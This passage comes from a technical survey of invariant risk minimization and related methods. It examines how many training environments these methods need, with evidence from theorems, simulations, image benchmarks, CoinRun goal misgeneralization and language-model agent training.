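Coloured MNIST also limits another of Rosenfeld and colleagues' arguments, that ERM would do as well as IRM if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments. That is plausible if the colour's disagreement rate ranges evenly from 0 to 1 in training, since colour is then useless on average. But the training rates in Coloured MNIST are 10% and 20%, and the test rate is 90%. IRM succeeds and ERM fails in this situation, where the training inputs cover all the test inputs but the training environments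 are very different from the test environment.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result for nonlinear representations. They divide the input into a part $X_1$, whose relation to the label never changes, and a part $X_2$, which may behave in any way. Every distribution that keeps the fixed relation between $X_1$ and the label is a possible environment. Representations and classifiers may be any continuous functions, and a representation is invariant if the whole distribution of the label given its output, not just the average, is the same in every environment.

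Under squared error, they show that any solution of the full two-level IRM problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover all possible values of $X_1$.
3. The representation has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
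4. The label has a continuous probability density given $X_1$, and this density also varies continuously with $X_1$.

For classification with cross-entropy, the fourth condition instead requires that at least two labels be possible for every value of $X_1$. This excludes the example in which the stable feature completely determined the label. The second condition excludes the blood test with a gap between 1 and 2.

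The proof shows that any representation that is invariant across all these environments must be a function of $X_1$ alone. If it depended on $X_2$, its relation to the label would change in some environment. Minimising the training risk then gives the best predictor based on $X_1$, which is also the best in the worst case.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1, because that theorem's predictor only comes close to satisfying the constraint. Toyota and Fukumizu assume an exact solution of the two-level problem and do not consider IRMv1. Their first condition also assumes what a sufficient number of environments is supposed to provide. They cite linear models in which that condition is known to hold, but do not establish which training environments would satisfy it in their more general setting, so their theorem does not give the number of environments needed.

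## What do experiments show about the number of environments?

An experiment can test a predicted number of environments only if its data follow the model used to derive the prediction. A few simulations meet this condition, but most studies with images, games or language-model agents don't. When accuracy rises with more environments in those studies, the result is consistent with the theory's prediction that more environments help, but it doesn't test how many are needed.

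### Simulations that follow the Gaussian model

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested IRM's threshold most directly, in a simulation where IRM needed seven environments to discard six spurious dimensions. They used the same penalty weight and learning rate in all five runs, but had to search for a pair that worked. So IRM can succeed at its threshold, but someone who doesn't know the right answer might not find settings that work.

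Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, chose settings without that knowledge. They designed three small problems, each with five stable and five spurious features, and a scrambled version of each in which a fixed rotation mixes the features. Every environment had 10,000 training samples. At test time they shuffled the spurious features between examples, so only a rule that ignored those features would do well. For each method they tried 20 random settings, kept the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments, and repeated this process 50 times.

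The table gives test errors for the unscrambled problems with three environments, averaged across them. The oracle is ERM trained on data with shuffled spurious features.

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle | IRMv1 with 2 to 10 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.4 | Close to the oracle |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 0% | Worse than ERM |
| Small stable differences | 48% | 49% | 0% | Close to the oracle from about six |

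The last problem is an instance of the Gaussian model with equal variances, so theory predicts a threshold of six environments, and IRMv1 succeeds at about that number. Scrambling the features does not change this. Aubin and colleagues also held the number of environments at three while adding spurious dimensions, and every method did worse, as the theory predicts.

The regression problem also has five spurious features, yet three environments are enough. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, explains why. The environments differ only in one number, the variance $\sigma^2$ of the stable features and of the label's noise. Let $b$ be the vector of weights that a linear predictor puts on the spurious features. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment exactly when

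$$\sigma^2 K + \|b\|^2 = 0,$$

where $K$ depends on the predictor but not on the environment. The second term comes from the spurious features' own noise, which has variance 1 everywhere. If the equation holds for two different values of $\sigma^2$, both $K$ and $\|b\|^2$ must be zero, so the predictor ignores the spurious features. Two environments are therefore enough for any number of spurious dimensions. This agrees with another of their results, that adding spurious dimensions did not hurt IRMv1 on this problem.

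IRMv1 still failed on the cow problem when given more environments. The stable features in this problem determine the label completely, but their scale is a hundred times smaller than that of the background features. A linear rule therefore needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent has difficulty finding such weights. A rule based on the background can also reach almost zero training error, so it incurs little invariance penalty.

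Wang and colleagues used the classification problems from this set to test invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR). In the problem with small stable differences, the spurious variance is the same in every environment. This violates the assumptions of ISR-Cov, so they added variants in which the variance changes.

### Thirty-two spurious dimensions

Chen and colleagues compared methods on Gaussian data with three stable and 32 spurious dimensions, using three to 15 environments with 1,000 samples each. Every environment had its own random covariance, an assumption of their theorem for iterative feature matching (IFM). They reversed the spurious means in the test environments. A rule based on the stable features alone would be right 96% of the time.

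IFM had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments, followed by CORAL, the related feature-matching method. ERM and IRM did much worse. IRM's poor result was expected, because it needs at least 33 environments when there are 32 spurious dimensions, and the experiment used at most 15. The experiment therefore confirms that IRM fails with too few environments but cannot show how many it needs to succeed.

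For IFM, 15 environments is about the right number. One version projects the features three times, using separate environments each time. If each projection uses five of the 15, at most 10 spurious dimensions survive the first projection, two the second and none the third, according to the count of equations and unknowns described earlier. That count assumes unlimited data. With about 500 samples per class, a measured variance is typically off by 6%, so exact matching is impossible and IFM minimises the mismatch instead.

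In a second test they added a row of 28 noise pixels to each MNIST image. The average noise depends on the digit in the same way in all 12 training environments, but its covariance differs between them. At test the noise no longer depends on the digit. With a three-layer network, the accuracies were:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0% |
| IRM | 56.1% |
| CORAL, matching only the last layer | 65.2% |
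| CORAL, a separate group of environments for each layer | 75.5% |
| CORAL, all environments at every layer | 77.9% |

Matching at several layers helped much less when all three layers had the same width. With 24 units in each, the two multi-layer versions reached about 70%, against 67% for matching the last layer alone. This fits the idea behind IFM, which shrinks the representation step by step. But the theorem covers linear features. The test also always used 12 environments, so it does not measure how many environments this approach needs.

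In both tests, Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy in the test environments. The results therefore compare the methods at their best, and a team without test data might not do as well.

### Image benchmarks with two to five training domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods on seven image datasets with a common test suite, DomainBed. They held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point.

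The comparison between ERM and IRM depended on how they selected the settings. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, ERM first and IRM second:

| Data used to choose settings | Coloured MNIST | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0 / 51.8 | 67.0 / 66.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2 / 36.3 | 63.8 / 62.9 |
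| Images from the test domain | 58.5 / 70.2 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

IRM has a clear advantage only on Coloured MNIST, and only with settings chosen on test images. Without that dataset, IRM's average in the last row would be 69.0, compared with 70.7 for ERM. Held-out images from the training domains are a poor basis for choosing settings on Coloured MNIST, because a network that uses colour scores higher on those images when the colour relation reverses only in the test domain.

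Each of these datasets has three to six domains, leaving two to five for training. In the binomial model, three training domains give a 99% chance of exposing a spurious feature only if at least 78% of all domains would expose it. Too few domains could therefore explain IRM's results, as Wang, Wu and Zhang argue.

But the datasets may not contain the problem that IRM is meant to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, except in Coloured MNIST, the domains change how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a picture of a dog has the label "dog" whether it is a photograph, a cartoon or a sketch. If the best prediction for each image is the same in every domain, IRM has no spurious features to discard, and more domains would not give it an advantage over ERM. The benchmark is good evidence that IRM seldom helps on datasets like these, but it does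 not measure how many environments IRM needs.

The number of training domains also understates the variety of images that shaped the model. Most of these networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested this effect in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* by retraining either the whole network or only its last layer. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office objects in four styles, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and retraining everything gave 65.5%. Training on the three training domains therefore added little to what the network had already learned from ImageNet.

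When the initial weights came from a method that uses ImageNet's pictures but not their labels, the order reversed. Training only the last layer gave 43.4%, and training the whole network gave 57.3%. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods either with such weights or by training from scratch.

They also recommend testing every model on several domains, because settings can be tuned to a single domain. On three domains of NICO++, a dataset that varies the background of each object, choosing settings on the test domain raised average accuracy by 1.26 points. When the same settings were used for all three test domains, the gain fell to 0.72 points.

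A failure on a benchmark may also come from IRMv1 itself. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) found in a controlled study that small changes to the optimal predictor can make IRMv1 unstable and make it perform worse than ERM in new environments.

### From four domains to 192

Coloured MNIST allows a researcher to create as many domains as needed, each with its own colouring probability. Wang, Wu and Zhang drew the probabilities of using the opposite colour at random between 0 and 1, and tested on a domain where colour carries no information. With held-out training images used for model selection, they found these test accuracies, averaged over five runs:

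| Training domains | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 8 | 71.8% | 62.8% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 69.7% |
| 24 | 73.3% | 69.1% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| 96 | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

The best stable rule reaches 75%, and both methods approach it. The seven other methods also generally improve, with some fluctuations. Wang, Wu and Zhang present these results as support for their lower bound on the number of domains, but a simpler explanation for much of ERM's improvement is that colour becomes less informative in the pooled data as the number of domains grows, because it agrees with the label in some domains and disagrees in others.

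A perfect ERM classifier would follow colour instead of shape only if the average probability of the opposite colour were below 25% or above 75%. The chance of this is 25% with two random domains, 8% with four and about 1% with eight. At test, the classifier would be right 50% of the time if it followed colour and 75% if it followed shape, so its expected accuracy would be 68.8% with two domains and 72.9% with four. The measured accuracy with four domains was lower, at 67.0%, perhaps because the network learned from limited data.

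In principle, IRM could discard the colour after two domains, because two random probabilities are almost certain to differ. Its slow improvement is therefore due to the practical training method, not the number of environments that invariance requires. Wang, Wu and Zhang used default settings throughout, although IRM is known to be sensitive to tuning.

They also varied the number of images per domain, which was normally 7,000. With 1,000 images, accuracy fluctuated a lot as they added domains, but with 2,000 or more it rose steadily. They ran each of these tests only once.

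A repeat of the main experiment used digits rotated by random angles between 0 and 90 degrees, one per environment, and tested at 45 degrees. The closest training angle is on average 15 degrees from the test angle with two environments, but only about a quarter of a degree from it with 192. A network can then do well by learning from digits at almost the same angle, so the improvement with more environments doesn't show that it has learned what stays the same under rotation.

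### Two domains that differ more

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) made two training domains less alike, rather than adding more, to explain why ERM sometimes does well with few domains. In one version of Coloured MNIST, the colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training domain and 20% in the other. In a second version, these rates are 10% and 50%. In the test domain for both versions, the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

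| Method | Trained on 10% and 20% | Trained on 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Partial IRM, a variant of IRM | 18.4% | 58.5% |
| ERM on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

When the two training environments were more similar, none of the ten methods compared reached 43% on the test domain, and IRM did far worse than in the original 2019 experiment. When the environments differed more, IRM overtook ERM.

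Swapping the colours in the test images showed how much the networks relied on colour. On images from the 10% domain, the swap lowered ERM's accuracy by 54.7 points after training on the similar pair and by 32.7 points after training on the other pair. The corresponding drops for IRM were 67.2 and 9.9 points.

Zheng and Teng conclude that a larger difference between training domains helps a model learn stable relations. The theory predicts this for IRM, because a larger difference increases the penalty for a compromise on colour. ERM has no such penalty, but it is affected by the average rate of disagreement, which the experiment also changes. This average is 15% in the similar pair of domains and 30% in the other, so colour is more reliable than shape in the first pair (85% against 75%) and less reliable in the second (70% against 75%). Training on rates of 5% and 25% would have separated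 the two explanations by doubling the difference without changing the average.

Their regression experiment has a similar problem. It compares three training domains with 30, and ERM comes much closer to the true relation with 30. The spurious variable is the label plus noise, and the noise variance is 1, 2 and 3 in the three domains and runs from 1 to 30 in the others. ERM's weight on this variable is

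$$\frac{1}{1+\bar c},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average noise variance. This is 0.33 with three domains and 0.06 with 30. A single domain with a noise variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06. The improvement comes from a noisier spurious variable and requires neither many domains nor any difference between them.

Their main theorem does not answer the question either. It gives an upper limit on the share of domains where an estimated rule is far from the true one, and this limit approaches zero under favourable conditions. But the theorem is supposed to hold for every estimate, including a rule that gets every label wrong in every domain, so it can't be correct as stated.

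### Levels of a video game

In reinforcement learning, a program can generate thousands of training situations. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well trained agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The game generates each level from a numeric seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. With enough training levels and time, standard algorithms learn to play nearly all CoinRun levels well.

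However, such an agent may have learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both earn the same reward as long as the coin is at the right end. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on this failure, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels of this type and tested on 50,000 levels where the coin could be elsewhere. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, 3.63 percentage points above the paper's baseline. The paper suggests that avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could account for the difference.

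In terms of the binomial model, the revealing probability $p$ was zero, so the agent could learn no more about the goal from 100,000 levels than from ten. It did learn from them to handle obstacles, which varied from level to level.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment that varied $p$, or something close to it. Different agents trained with different shares of levels that had the coin in a random place. The larger this share, the less often the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level.

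A level with a moved coin corresponds to a revealing environment, and the share of such levels is the chance that a random level is revealing. But the binomial model gives only the probability that the training set includes enough of these levels, and with 100,000 levels that probability is almost always close to 1. Even if only one level in 10,000 had a moved coin, the chance of having none would be about 0.005%. The model would therefore predict success at almost any share above zero, whereas the agents improved gradually as the share rose.

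The difference arises mainly because these agents maximise their average reward, just as ERM minimises average error. They don't compare levels or penalise a strategy for failing in a few. Suppose an agent that always runs right collects 59% of the moved coins and all the others. If 1% of levels have a moved coin, it loses only about 0.4% of the possible reward, so it has little to gain by changing its behaviour. The share of levels with a moved coin therefore acts as a weight in an average, much like the average colour rate in the digit experiments.

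A single level is not an environment in IRM's sense. The experiment has only two environments, one with the coin at the end of the level and one with the coin in a random place. Changing the share of levels from each changes the mixture without adding a third environment. IRM could use both environments if each level were labelled with the one it came from.

Moving the coin also does not always correct an agent that runs right. The agent will pick up a coin that lies in its path, and the reward then reinforces the wrong strategy. If the agent jumps over the coin, it gets no reward for the coin and may not learn that the coin mattered. The share of levels that would correct the agent is therefore smaller than the share with a moved coin, and it depends on what the agent already does.

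Small changes can be enough if they are frequent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed at random in the rightmost 20% of every training level, so nearly every level differed slightly from the original design. The agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one in training.

The levels don't have to supply a reward. The 2023 paper also reports that an agent learned the right goal after it continued training on levels with moved coins without being told whether it had succeeded.

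### Language-model agents

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks in simulated environments. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied how such training affects performance elsewhere. They used four domains: shopping on a website (WebShop), a puzzle about pushing boxes (Sokoban), household chores (ALFWorld) and laboratory tasks (SciWorld). They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on one domain at a time and tested it on the other three, repeating each experiment three times. The table gives success rates in per cent outside the training domain:

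| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

Training raised success in the training domain by 20 to 61 points but lowered it in every other domain. Training on SciWorld or Sokoban reduced success elsewhere the least, although Sokoban, a puzzle about boxes, looks less like real work than household chores do. Liu and colleagues suggest that domains help more when they give the agent more information to read and require longer plans. They call this evidence indicative because it covers only four domains.

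The starting model in the table had already gone through supervised training on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. This training protected the domains it covered. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, success on WebShop fell by 11% of its initial value, compared with 56% for a model without the supervised training. But the supervised training made performance on Sokoban, which it did not cover, more vulnerable. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, success on Sokoban fell by 36%, whereas without the supervised training it rose by 2%.

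They also changed the training domains by adding short irrelevant passages to what the agent reads in about half of its attempts. An agent doing household chores might read that the wall is blue or that a monitor shows a shopping page. The goal, actions and reward remain the same. For the model in the table, this raised the combined success rate in the other domains by 7% after training on ALFWorld, 33% after WebShop and 6% after Sokoban.

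The added text resembles a revealing environment in that it varies details that should not affect the agent's decisions. But Liu and colleagues did not check whether the agents had relied on such details before the text was added, and the text may also have helped by making the tasks harder to read. They always trained on a single domain, so their results concern the kind of environment, not the number. Training on two or three of the domains at once, with the total amount of training held fixed, would test the effect of the number.
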